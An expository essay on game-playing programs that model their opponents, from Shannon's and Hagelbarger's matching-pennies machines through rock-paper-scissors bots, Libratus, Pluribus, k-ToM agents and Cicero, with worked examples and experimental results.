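Shannon's machine was a simplified version of SEER ("sequence extrapolating robot"), which his colleague David Hagelbarger had built. Hagelbarger had a practical purpose. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* says that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment could be valuable to a telephone company whose customers' needs keep changing.

SEER also distinguishes eight situations, but it defines them by its own wins, losses and switches instead of the person's. Each situation has a counter that goes up by one whenever repeating SEER's last choice would have won and down by one whenever switching would have. The counter stops at +3 and −3, which limits the influence of old evidence. SEER also records whether it won the last two times it was in that situation. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If it won once, it follows the counter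 with a probability of three in four, and if it lost both times, it plays at random.

In his 1956 paper, Hagelbarger recorded 9,795 rounds against people, of which SEER won 5,218, or 53.3%. A machine that only guessed would have less than one chance in ten billion of doing so well, so SEER had certainly found some pattern in people's play. But in a game of 100 rounds, it would win only about three more than by guessing.

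Hagelbarger and Shannon also connected their machines through an umpire device and let them play each other several thousand times. Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45, although it used only half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and ran ten games. After 50 rounds, either machine could be ahead, because they had too little data. After 200 rounds, Shannon's led in every game, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average.

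Neither machine has beliefs or wishes for the other to discover, yet one reliably beats the other by finding patterns in its moves. A program that beats another machine may not beat people. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a third program, which beat both old machines by looking for longer patterns, and tried it on a few people. They say it usually won, but they published no scores because the results varied so much from person to person.

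### Ten moves by hand

A simplified version of that third program illustrates pattern matching. Before each round, it looks at the last two coins the person showed, finds every earlier time she showed the same two in the same order, and predicts the coin that followed most often. If the pair is new or the counts are tied, it makes no prediction and picks a coin at random.

Suppose the person shows H T H H T H T H H T, where H is heads and T is tails:

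| Round | Last two coins | What followed them before | Forecast | She shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | None | H |
| 2 | – | – | None | T |
| 3 | H T | Nothing yet | None | H |
| 4 | T H | Nothing yet | None | H |
| 5 | H H | Nothing yet | None | T |
| 6 | H T | H once | H | H |
| 7 | T H | H once | H | T |
| 8 | H T | H twice | H | H |
| 9 | T H | H once, T once | None | H |
| 10 | H H | T once | T | T |

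The program makes four forecasts, and three are right. It guesses in the other six rounds and would win three of them on average, for an expected total of six wins in ten rounds. In round 11 it would forecast heads, because heads has followed H T all three times.

However, the person showed heads six times, so always showing heads would also have won six rounds. She switched sides in seven of the nine rounds after the first, so a program that started with a random side and then always predicted a switch would have won 7.5 rounds on average. Over ten rounds, the pattern matcher looks no better than predictors that store almost nothing. Any advantage would appear later, when it has enough examples to learn which pairs this person switches after.

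### Why people have habits

Most people have a mistaken idea of randomness. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, summarise decades of research in which people made up sequences of coin flips. The sequences had about the right number of heads, but too few long runs of the same face. A fair coin tossed 100 times has about an 80% chance of landing the same way at least six times in a row. Someone who thinks six heads in a row can't be random will switch to tails before the sixth, and a program that counts her past choices will learn when to expect the switch.

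People can learn to make more random choices. In one of the studies Brockbank and Vul cite, participants who repeatedly received statistics about their own sequences eventually produced sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's on those statistics. In other studies they cite, people playing matching pennies were more random than people asked to make up a sequence, and the directions of professional footballers' penalty kicks were highly random.

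But a poor sense of randomness doesn't fully explain how people play against each other. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* reviews studies in which players use each move about a third of the time, but choose the next one partly based on the opponent's last move and who won. Someone just trying to look random would have no reason to consider either. The paper argues that players are trying to outwit each other, which makes sense because random play can't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A pattern in a player's moves may therefore come from reasoning about the opponent.

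People are not very good at finding patterns in each other's choices. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) had 58 pairs of students play 300 rounds. On average, one player finished 19 wins ahead, compared with 11 expected from random play. The wins did not come in streaks, so the better player had probably noticed a stable tendency rather than tracked changes in the opponent's strategy.

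The researchers also calculated how much a perfect exploiter could have won from each of eight habits. The results ranged from about 40 to 90 wins per game, but these figures are too high because each table was applied to the same rounds that supplied its counts. With a table of nine situations, an exploiter would appear to gain about 44 wins even from a completely random player. A fairer test is to have a program look for the habit during the game, using only earlier rounds to predict the next one.

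### Eight bots, each with one habit to exploit

In Brockbank and Vul's 2021 experiment, 192 students each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of eight bots, knowing nothing about their opponent or its strategy. Each bot counted one kind of pattern in earlier rounds, used the counts to predict the student's most likely next move, and played the move that beats it.

Several bots tracked the change from one move to the next instead of the moves themselves. Going from rock to paper is a step up, because paper beats rock. Going from rock to scissors is a step down, and playing rock again is a stay.

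| What the bot counted | Counts it kept | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the student's own last move | 3 | 21 | Bot lost to 17 students |
| Steps from the bot's last move | 3 | 26 | Bot lost to 22 students |
| Steps, separately for each last move by the student | 9 | 24 | No clear winner |
| Steps, separately for each last move by the bot | 9 | 28 | Bot lost on average |
| Steps after a win, a loss or a tie | 9 | 22 | No clear winner |
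| Moves after each combination of both players' last moves | 27 | 25 | Bot won on average |
| Moves after the student's own last two moves | 27 | 20 | Bot beat 16 students |
| Steps after each combination of last step and last result | 27 | 26 | Bot beat 22 students |

The average margins ranged from about 50 wins in the students' favour to about 50 in the bot's. If a third of the rounds are ties, a margin of 50 means the winner wins 125 rounds and the loser 75.

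Students finished ahead of the simplest bots by exploiting how the bots reacted to them, since getting rid of a habit entirely would only have brought them level. For example, if a student has stepped up most of the time, the bot will predict paper after she plays rock, so it will play scissors. If she stays with rock, she wins. A student could learn this by trial and error without ever putting it into words, so the scores don't show that she knew what the bot was doing.

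With 27 counts, most students could neither exploit the bot nor avoid losing to it. They said they were trying as hard as the others, so the losses probably weren't due to boredom. The complexity of the habit seems to matter, though Brockbank and Vul point out that the difficulty could be in remembering so many combinations or in using them. At each level of complexity, students did better when the habit involved the bot's moves than when it involved only their own. The researchers know of no clear explanation for this.

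Bots won more when they exploited habits that people had shown more strongly against human opponents in the earlier study (a correlation of 0.96 across the eight bots). People generally kept their habits, at least the complicated ones, even when an opponent was punishing them for it. A system can therefore beat most people over 300 rounds using a table of 27 numbers.

### Iocaine Powder and second-guessing

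A simple pattern matcher is vulnerable to an opponent who works out what it is doing. The programmer Dan Egnor dealt with this in Iocaine Powder, which won the first international RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) programming competition in 1999. Programs in the competition played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The program is named after a poison in *The Princess Bride*, where a character tries to work out which of two cups is safe by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to choose.

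Iocaine Powder begins with ordinary forecasts. One method looks for the most recent stretch of play that resembles the present one and sees what followed it, and another counts how often the opponent has used each move. The program then considers three ways to use each forecast. If the forecast is rock, they are:

| Assumption | Opponent plays | Program plays |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent follows the pattern | Rock | Paper |
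| The opponent expects paper and beats it | Scissors | Rock |
| The opponent expects rock and beats it | Paper | Scissors |

One more step of second-guessing leads back to rock and paper, so three versions cover every depth. The program also applies the same methods to its own past moves to estimate what an opponent using them would expect it to play, which gives it three more options. It tracks how each option would have done so far and uses the one with the best recent results. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of this program and a later champion, Greenberg, to combining many predictors and counter-strategies with a rule for choosing among them.

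As the table above shows, each extra layer of "she thinks that I think" moves the answer one place around a circle of three. The program chooses the number of places by checking which would have won most often. If a forecast keeps missing by one place, the correction works whether the opponent is second-guessing the program or simply has a pattern that the forecast misread. A commenter in *Iocaine Powder* (2019), a MetaFilter forum thread, was impressed that the program "basically contains a theory of mind", at least within its game, but its method can be described without one.

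Other designs, such as the program that plays Shannon's game in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019), start with reasoning levels instead of adding them to a pattern matcher.

### A bot with "Theory of Mind" in its comments

Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that play rock-paper-scissors. In each of 20 iterations, the model received information about the strongest programs so far and wrote a new one to beat them. The researchers then tested the new programs against 43 from the RoShamBo competitions. Over 1,000 rounds, the best new program won an average of 238 more rounds than it lost, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition.

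The program runs 32 predictors, each of which forecasts the opponent's next move. A predictor earns a point whenever it is right, and all scores shrink by 1.5% a round so that recent results count most. The program then takes a vote, weighting each predictor's forecast by the fifth power of its score. A predictor that is right 60% of the time will have about 1.5 times the score of one that is right 40% of the time, but more than seven times the weight in the vote.

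Most of the 32 are familiar pattern matchers. Eight are *Markov predictors*, each of which bases its forecast on a fixed number of recent moves, from one to eight. Another 11 predict that the opponent will repeat her move from a certain number of rounds ago. But the comments in the code describe the last six as "Theory of Mind", five at "Level 1" and one at "Level 2".

A Level 1 component uses a Markov predictor, built from a table of the program's own moves, to predict the program's next move. It then predicts that the opponent will play the move that beats it. For example, the table may show that the program usually plays rock after playing paper and then scissors. The component is designed on the assumption that the opponent has noticed this pattern, so it predicts that the opponent will play paper.

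The Level 2 component first checks which of five kinds of table has best predicted the opponent. It assumes that the opponent uses the same kind to predict the program, and then repeats the Level 1 calculation with it. This adds a choice between tables but no further step of reasoning about what the other player thinks. Apart from random tie-breaking, its forecast always matches one that a Level 1 component has already made, so in effect it gives that forecast a second vote. In one of the five cases it makes no forecast, because the published code stores the program's reactions to the opponent's last move under one kind of label and then searches for them under another.

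The label explains where the idea came from, because to think of counting your own habits, you have to consider that someone else may be counting them. Assuming that the opponent counts the program's habits also reduces the data needed. To build a table of how she responds to each pair of its moves, the program would have to observe her response to every pair several times. A Level 1 component can forecast her response from the program's own record, and if the program's habits change, the forecast can change before she has reacted.

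This is belief tracking in a limited sense, because the program keeps updating an estimate of what an opponent who studies its moves would expect. But it bases that estimate only on past moves, so a tip to the opponent or a change in the payoffs would not affect its forecasts until the opponent played differently. Hennes and colleagues describe this component as an explicit second-order model and see "higher-order reasoning" in the programs. They also call the overall strategy "brute-force pattern matching", which fits the code better. Their scores are for the whole program, so they don't show how many of the 238 wins came from the six labelled components.

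### Brain scans and previous choices

Habits can also provide a baseline for predictions that seem unrelated to them. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, scanned 14 people with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants watched a stream of letters and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt like it. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A pattern classifier could use activity near the front of the brain to predict their choice of button with about 60% accuracy, up to seven seconds before they felt they had decided.

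A 50% baseline may be too low even though participants pressed the two buttons about equally often, because each press can depend on the one before. A person who switches buttons 60% of the time will use each one about half the time, but anyone who knows her last press can predict the next with 60% accuracy by guessing that she will switch.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How predictable are "spontaneous decisions" and "hidden intentions"?*, tested that possibility by giving people the same kind of choice without a scanner and training the same kind of classifier on their previous responses. Its accuracy was slightly above 60%, about the same as with brain scans.

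This doesn't prove that the scans had picked up traces of earlier presses. Lages and Jaworska studied different people, who may have had stronger habits. Soon and colleagues had also checked whether information carried over between trials and reported that it did not. Members of their group later disputed the criticism. Even if both methods predicted the same choices, the brain activity could still be an early stage of the decision, since a habit of switching has to arise somewhere in the brain. But we can't conclude from the 60% figure alone that a scanner reveals more about the next choice than a list of previous ones.

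A direct test would use both sources on the same presses and measure how much the scan improves on the list. If the scan raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, an experimenter would need about 580 presses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one press every 20 seconds, that would take more than three hours in the scanner.

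## Game programs with and without a model of the opponent

Shannon's machine and its successors keep a record of the player they face. Some of the strongest game programs keep no such record, yet their opponents can still believe that the program understood how they think. In January 2017, a poker program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, sometimes with bets far larger than the pot, which human players rarely made. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from the match that a strong enough system will exploit "patterns in human expectations". It also wrongly describes Libratus as a neural network, and the program's actual calculations suggest a simpler explanation.

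### How self-play approaches an equilibrium

Libratus learned by *self-play*, practising both sides of the game. Brown and Sandholm explain the method, a form of *regret minimisation*, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The program starts by choosing at random. In each practice hand, it calculates what each action available to one player would have earned and subtracts what that player's current mix of actions earns on average. The difference is the action's *regret*.

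Suppose folding would lose 1 chip, calling would win 2 and raising would win 5, and the program currently chooses each a third of the time. It wins 2 chips on average, so the regrets are −3, 0 and +3. The program adds them to its running totals for that situation and is more likely to raise the next time the situation comes up.

The other side also learns. If the program raises too often, the other side learns to call, so raising earns less and its regret falls. In matching pennies, play swings back and forth between heads and tails, but the average over all the practice rounds settles near half of each. Likewise, in any two-player zero-sum game, both sides' average strategies approach an equilibrium as their average regret approaches zero.

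### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to practise one by one. Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, first solved a smaller version of the game that treats similar bets as identical and, in the later rounds, similar hands as identical. Libratus follows this solution, the *blueprint*, early in a hand. From the third betting round on, it works out a finer strategy for the situation it has reached.

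Earlier programs that refined their play in this way assumed that the opponent would also follow the blueprint, and an opponent could exploit that by playing differently. Libratus doesn't assume this. It calculates as if the opponent, whatever her cards, could either enter the newly solved part of the game or take what she could expect under the blueprint. A good solution leaves her almost nothing to gain by entering, so it remains sound however she plays.

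The calculation includes the probability of each hand that Libratus itself might hold, given its bets so far. These are the probabilities that an ideal opponent who knew Libratus's strategy would infer, so they don't track what the actual opponent believes. After the same bets, they would be the same for a professional and for a beginner who had no idea what the bets meant.

Equilibrium play can still feel like mind reading to an opponent, even though the program would bet the same way against anyone. Suppose Libratus bets the size of the pot, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff. If a third of these bets are bluffs (or 40%, for a bet of twice the pot), a player who can beat only a bluff earns the same on average whether she calls or folds. She will sometimes call and lose to a strong hand, and sometimes fold to a bluff, and calling more or less often won't improve her average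 result.

The professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days for shares of a $200,000 prize. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game. That adds up to about 17,600 big blinds. According to Brown and Sandholm, the techniques used no human data, so the program had no information about human habits to draw on. The professionals may have lost money because they were unprepared for its huge bets, but nothing in the program represented what they expected.

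Libratus did use its opponents' moves for one purpose. It used bets that the blueprint didn't cover to decide which missing parts of its strategy to work out next. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes this as fixing the holes that opponents had found, which brought the program closer to equilibrium. The repaired strategy was designed to be harder for anyone to beat, though a professional whose favourite odd-sized bet suddenly stopped working could easily think that the program had figured him out.

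Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus, a later program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments with six players at the table. In the first, two well-known professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. In the second, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Pluribus won the first by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the second by 48, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. The article quotes Brown as saying that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to study it and adapt. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from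 its results rather than from a theorem.

### What equilibrium play gives up

In matching pennies, a machine that always shows heads earns 0.2 pennies a round against a person who shows heads 60% of the time. Equilibrium play, which picks heads or tails with equal probability, breaks even, so it gives up 20 pennies over 100 rounds.

But the machine that always shows heads is itself easy to exploit. If the person notices and switches to tails, the machine loses a penny every round, and 20 such rounds wipe out the profit from the first 100. Mixing in some tails reduces the gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. A machine that shows heads with probability a earns 0.2 × (2a − 1) a round while the person keeps her habit, and loses 2a − 1 a round if she switches to tails. At a = 0.75, it gains 0.1 or loses 0.5, so the possible loss is still five times the gain.

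Brown and Sandholm chose a fixed strategy for Pluribus partly because an opponent can change her play at any moment. They add that existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. A player may leave the table before a program has enough data on her.

### Models of a particular opponent

To gain the extra 0.2, a program has to learn something about the person it is playing. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) distinguish six broad kinds of opponent model. One is the assumption that the opponent is perfectly rational, so in their terms even an equilibrium program has a model, though it uses the same one for every opponent. Programs that adapt to a particular player mostly use counts, types, learned adaptation or recursive reasoning.

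The simplest model of an opponent is a count of her past actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each action gets a small starting count, which goes up by one whenever the opponent chooses that action, and the forecast for an action is its count divided by the total. If heads and tails both start at 1 and the opponent shows six heads and four tails, the forecast of heads is 7/12, or about 58%. If she never changes her strategy, the forecast approaches her true frequencies as play continues.

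#### Inferring a type

A program can learn faster if it starts with a few possible types of player and works out which one it is facing. Suppose a poker program assumes that an opponent is one of two types, which it considers equally likely at the start. The first type is bluffing in 10% of its big bets, and the second in 40%. Two of the opponent's first three big bets then turn out to be bluffs.

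| Type | Probability before | Chance of two bluffs in three | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs 10% | 0.5 | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 | 0.0135 | 9% |
| Bluffs 40% | 0.5 | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288 | 0.144 | 91% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the two, 0.1575. This is *Bayes' rule*, which weights each explanation by how well it predicted what happened. The forecast chance that the next big bet is a bluff is the average of the two bluffing rates, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.914 × 40% + 0.086 × 10%, or about 37%.

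This change in the forecast is enough to change the program's play. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets another 100, and the program's hand can beat only a bluff. Calling wins 200 chips if the opponent is bluffing and loses 100 if he isn't, so it gains chips on average when the chance of a bluff is more than one in three. Before the three bets, the forecast was 25% and the program should have folded. After them, it should call, which gains about 12 chips on average.

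A simple count, starting at 1 for bluffs and 1 for honest bets, would give a 60% chance of a bluff after the same three bets. The forecast based on types is lower because no type bluffs more than 40% of the time. The lower forecast is an advantage only if the types are right.

#### Learning to adapt

A neural network can also learn to adapt to opponents without making explicit forecasts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, train one strategy network against many artificial opponents. In each training step, a copy of the network plays briefly against an opponent and adjusts its settings. Training then updates the original network so that its adjusted copies play better. The trained network may play unremarkably at first, but it needs only a few games to adapt well to a new player. A second procedure creates training opponents designed to be hard to exploit and different from each other.

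Wu and colleagues tested the method on two poker games and a simple soccer game, and report that it adapts quickly to unfamiliar styles of play. They call this *implicit* opponent modelling. The network stores what it has learned about a player across its adjusted settings and produces no forecast to compare with the player's choices. A tester therefore can't use the Brier score and has to look at how the network's play changes.

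#### When a model makes play worse

An opponent model can also make a program play worse. Goodman and Lucas tested two planning methods in a simple war game and varied how well the assumed opponent matched the real one. One method, Monte Carlo tree search, generally did better with a model, even an inaccurate one. The other, which improves whole plans by random mutation, did worse with an inaccurate model. It did better with no explicit model when the opponent was unknown and computing time was short. They also cite work on the card game Spades, in which programs played best with a correct model but a wrong one could lead to heavy losses.

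### Hidden cards

The program in the bluffing example saw all three of the opponent's hands. In real poker, players usually show their cards only if someone calls the last bet, so a program that folds gets no evidence of whether the opponent was bluffing. With its original forecast of 25%, the program should fold to every big bet, and if that forecast is too low, it will never see the bluffs that would correct it. If the program calls to see the cards and the forecast is right, it loses an average of 25 chips each time.

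A big bet gives some information about the opponent's type even when his cards stay hidden. Suppose strong hands come up 30% of the time and both types always bet big with them. To reach their bluffing rates, the first type must make a big bet in a third of all hands and the second in half. A single big bet with hidden cards then raises the probability that he is the second type from 50% to 60%. If the cards are shown and the bet was a bluff, the probability rises to 86%. But these figures depend on what he does with strong hands, which the program would also have to learn.

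Ganzfried explains why hidden cards make it hard to count an opponent's moves. In chess or matching pennies, a program can keep a separate count for each situation the opponent has faced. In poker, the opponent's situation includes his cards, so it is often unclear which count to increase. The program has to consider every hand he might have held and how likely he was to play each one that way, but those likelihoods are what the counts are meant to estimate.

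Programs usually deal with this by using Bayesian Best Response, which draws a limited number of complete strategies at random, treats them as types, and updates their probabilities. Ganzfried calls a method *consistent* if its model always approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of games grows, whichever strategies it drew. He proves that Bayesian Best Response is not consistent, even against an opponent who never changes strategy.

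Suppose the opponent actually bluffs in 25% of his big bets, which matches neither of the two types of bluffer. The program's first forecast, the average of 10% and 40%, is right. After 100 bets with 25 bluffs, however, the probability of the second type is almost 99%, because 40% fits the evidence better than 10% does. The forecast is now close to 40%, so the additional data has made it less accurate. The program therefore starts calling pot-sized bets and loses 25 chips on average each time.

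In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the program has sampled three possible opponent strategies whose average matches this exactly. Over time, the program still assigns all the probability to one of them, which plays rock 20% of the time and the other two moves 40% each. A program that chose its best response to that strategy would always play scissors, and anyone who noticed could beat it with rock.

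Ganzfried's alternative searches the whole range of possible strategies instead of weighting a few. He shows that finding the best fit is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, and that the answer approaches the opponent's true strategy if the observations are informative enough. The proof covers only opponents whose strategy stays fixed. Ganzfried calls this perhaps the simplest possible setting, and people who can see that they are losing are unlikely to keep the same strategy.

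### Safe exploitation

If a program's model of its opponent may be wrong or soon out of date, the program can limit how much it risks on that model. *Safe exploitation* means departing from equilibrium to take advantage of an opponent while keeping the equilibrium guarantee over the whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that, to do this, the program may risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes, meaning choices that lose even against equilibrium play.

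Ordinary matching pennies has no plain mistakes, so a machine that must be completely safe can't exploit even a strong habit. But suppose the person can again stand her coin on its edge and lose a penny. Once she does, the machine can bet that penny on her liking for heads by showing heads in the next round. If she shows tails, the machine loses the penny and goes back to flipping a fair coin. If she shows heads, it has two pennies to risk. Wins from its fair coin flips don't add to the amount it can risk, because they are luck.

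A safe program will therefore start to exploit a person only after she has made clear mistakes. An observer would see it play the same way against everyone at first, then differently against different people.

### Agents that model the other player's learning

A recursive model treats the opponent as modelling the program in turn. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) built a family of agents with such models, called *k-ToM agents*, for a hide-and-seek game with the same structure as matching pennies. ToM stands for theory of mind, and k is the depth of reasoning. A 0-ToM agent already predicts its opponent's habits, so it is level 1 on the scale used earlier for matching pennies.

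| Agent | Assumes that the opponent | Stores | Updates after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-ToM | has a tendency that drifts slowly | an estimate of the tendency and how uncertain it is | the estimate, towards what she just did |
| 1-ToM | is a 0-ToM agent | estimates of how fast she learns and how consistently she acts, which imply what she expects | those estimates, when her move is a surprise |
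| 2-ToM | is a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM agent | a probability for each, with separate estimates | the probabilities and the estimates |

A 0-ToM agent works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its forecast probability of heads. The log-odds are zero when heads and tails are equally likely. After each round, the agent changes them by its forecasting error times a multiplier, which it calculates from its uncertainty. For example, if the multiplier is fixed at 0.8 and the agent starts at 50%, its error is 0.5 when the person shows heads. The log-odds rise to 0.4, which is a forecast of 60%. Another heads raises the forecast to 67%, and a tails then lowers it to 55%. If the agent assumes that the person's tendency never drifts, its forecasts approach her overall frequency of heads.

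A 1-ToM agent does this calculation from its opponent's point of view. Suppose it plays Even and has shown heads, heads and tails. If the person learns like the 0-ToM agent above, she now expects heads with 55% probability. As Odd, she should therefore show tails, so the 1-ToM agent shows tails too. If she shows heads instead, she may be a faster learner who already expects tails, and the agent raises its estimate of her learning speed.

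A 2-ToM agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate its opponent's reasoning level, as the poker program did to identify bluffers. Suppose the agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be 0-ToM or 1-ToM, and that a 0-ToM opponent would show heads 30% of the time and a 1-ToM opponent 60%. If the opponent shows heads, the probability that she is 1-ToM rises to two thirds.

The 1-ToM agent tracks beliefs in a fuller sense than the predictors labelled "Theory of Mind" in the rock-paper-scissors program by Hennes and colleagues. It models how the other player forms expectations and what she wants, and it revises that model when she does something unexpected. *Reading wild minds*, which pitted these agents against seven primate species, says that 1-ToM attributes simple beliefs and desires to its opponent. But the agent learns about those beliefs and desires only from past moves, so, like those predictors,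 it would miss a tip given to the other player.

Depth of reasoning matters only if the players can affect each other. *Theory of Mind*, an earlier paper on the same agents, points out that if your actions can't affect me, I have no reason to care what you believe. Testing an agent against an opponent who flips coins and ignores its moves therefore can't show whether the agent reasons recursively.

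#### People against k-ToM agents

Devaine and colleagues had 26 people play 60-round sessions against a 0-ToM, a 1-ToM and a 2-ToM agent, and against a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time. Each person faced every opponent twice, once after being told they were playing hide-and-seek against other players and once after being told they were choosing between two slot machines.

In the hide-and-seek version, people finished 1.8 wins ahead on average, beating every opponent except the 2-ToM agent, with which they tied. With the slot machines, they finished 1.3 wins behind on average, losing to the 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents and tying with 0-ToM. The agents' results therefore depended on whether people thought they had an opponent.

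The slot-machine results fit the idea that recursion helps against people who simply follow the recent pattern, since 1-ToM assumes such a player. But all these margins are small, since a lead of 1.8 wins in 60 rounds is a score of roughly 31 to 29. An agent using a simple table of how people react to its last few moves might have found the same weakness. A formula based only on both players' recent moves correctly reproduced 86% of the simplest agent's choices, falling to 72% for the more sophisticated agents.

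These models also have a limit, described in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024). An agent can't correctly model a player who reasons more deeply than it does, which leaves it open to manipulation. But it can still detect that the other player's behaviour doesn't match its forecasts. The agents in the paper monitor this mismatch, and when it is too large they stop relying on the model and switch to a defensive strategy. In matching pennies, a machine in that position can go back to flipping a fair coin.

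### The program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a new program that plays Shannon's game using levels of reasoning. The program hides a treasure on the left or right, and a human volunteer wins by choosing the same side. At the lowest level, each player expects the other to repeat their last choice. At each higher level, a player makes the best response to an opponent one level below.

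With only two sides, the levels go round in a circle of four. Each one reduces to copying or reversing somebody's last choice, which in turn means repeating or switching depending on the last result:

| Volunteer's level | Her next choice | If she just won | If she just lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copy the program's last choice | Repeat | Switch |
| 1 | Reverse her own last choice | Switch | Switch |
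| 2 | Reverse the program's last choice | Switch | Repeat |
| 3 | Repeat her own last choice | Repeat | Repeat |

The program assumes that her level can change from round to round, and uses Bayes' rule to learn how likely a change is after a win and after a loss. It then chooses the side where it predicts she won't look. Even if her level were known for certain, the program would depart from its best response about one time in 20, which makes it harder to predict.

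Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that played randomly, in random order and without knowing that the two differed. The new program beat 27 of them, while the random one roughly broke even. A program that only guessed would have had about a 4 in a million chance of beating at least 27 people.

The last two columns of the table contain every possible combination of repeating or switching after a win and after a loss. Any player who follows a fixed rule of this kind therefore fits one of the four levels, whether she reasons about the program or acts out of habit. "Level 0", for example, is the habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss. The program's forecasts use the same inputs as Shannon's table.

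Beating 90% of people doesn't require very accurate forecasts either. If all the volunteers were equally predictable, a program that was right in 55% of rounds would, over 150 rounds, beat about 26 out of 30 of them. With the 53.3% success rate that Hagelbarger recorded for SEER, it would beat about 23.

Tian and colleagues compared their program only with random play, so their test doesn't rule out simpler predictors. They also ran it against simulated players who followed their model exactly. The results resembled those with real people, which they consider indirect support for the model. But a habit counter might have done equally well against both the simulated and the real players. A better comparison would have each volunteer also play 150 rounds against Shannon's machine.

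Researchers disagree about where to look for reasoning levels. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) applies them to a player's strategy for a whole repeated game instead of to single rounds, and models players' beliefs about others' strategies as well as their choices. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) explains that choices alone are hard to interpret because a sophisticated player who expects others to play badly may make the same choice as an unsophisticated one.

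### Cicero

In Diplomacy, a program can't do well by looking only for a strategy that is hard to beat, because players rarely get far without allies. The seven players negotiate in private, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them together. A program that has only played against itself may learn conventions that people don't share, which could make it harder to cooperate with them.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, therefore started from records of human games, as some chess programs do. It learned to predict each player's moves from the board and the messages so far. But people also make moves that simply serve their interests, so a planning step adjusts the forecasts. In simplified form:

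adjusted probability of a move ∝ human probability × exp(value of the move / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets how closely the forecast stays to recorded human behaviour. Suppose that, based on the records, France has a 70% chance of supporting Cicero and a 30% chance of attacking, but attacking is worth one point more to France. With λ = 1, the adjusted chance of an attack is 54%. Each move's value depends on what the other players do, so Cicero repeats the calculation for all players until the forecasts are consistent with each other. It then chooses a good move given those forecasts and writes messages that fit its plan.

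In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Unlike Libratus, it forecast what people would do and planned around those forecasts. It based them mainly on how people in general play, since it stored no information about individual players from one game to the next. Within a game, though, a player's messages could change its forecast for that player.

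The league score covers the whole system, including its negotiating, so it doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were. To test that, a researcher could keep the board the same, vary what France has written, and check whether the forecasts match France's actual moves.

### Changing only the opponent

The difference between Libratus and a program that models individuals suggests a general test of whether a system changes its play to its advantage when only the opponent changes. A tester keeps the rules, the starting position and the system's settings the same, clears its memory, and swaps in another player. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* uses this design to study people. Its 48 participants played 16 games each against the biased random sequence and the three k-ToM agents, and they saw the same choices on the screen whichever opponent they faced. Researchers now put language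 models in the participants' place.

In matching pennies, the tester could use two scripted opponents, one who shows heads 60% of the time and one who shows heads 40% of the time. After the system has played each of them for a while, the tester freezes what it has learned and tries it against both:

| Strategy | Earnings a round against 60% heads | Earnings a round against 40% heads |
|---|---|---|
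| Learned against 60% heads (always heads) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Learned against 40% heads (always tails) | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Equilibrium (fair coin) | 0 | 0 |

A system that has learned about its opponent earns 0.4 more per round against the player it learned from than against the other player. A tester has an 80% chance of detecting this difference with about 75 rounds against each player. If she can't freeze the system, she can swap the opponents without warning and see whether its earnings drop and then recover.

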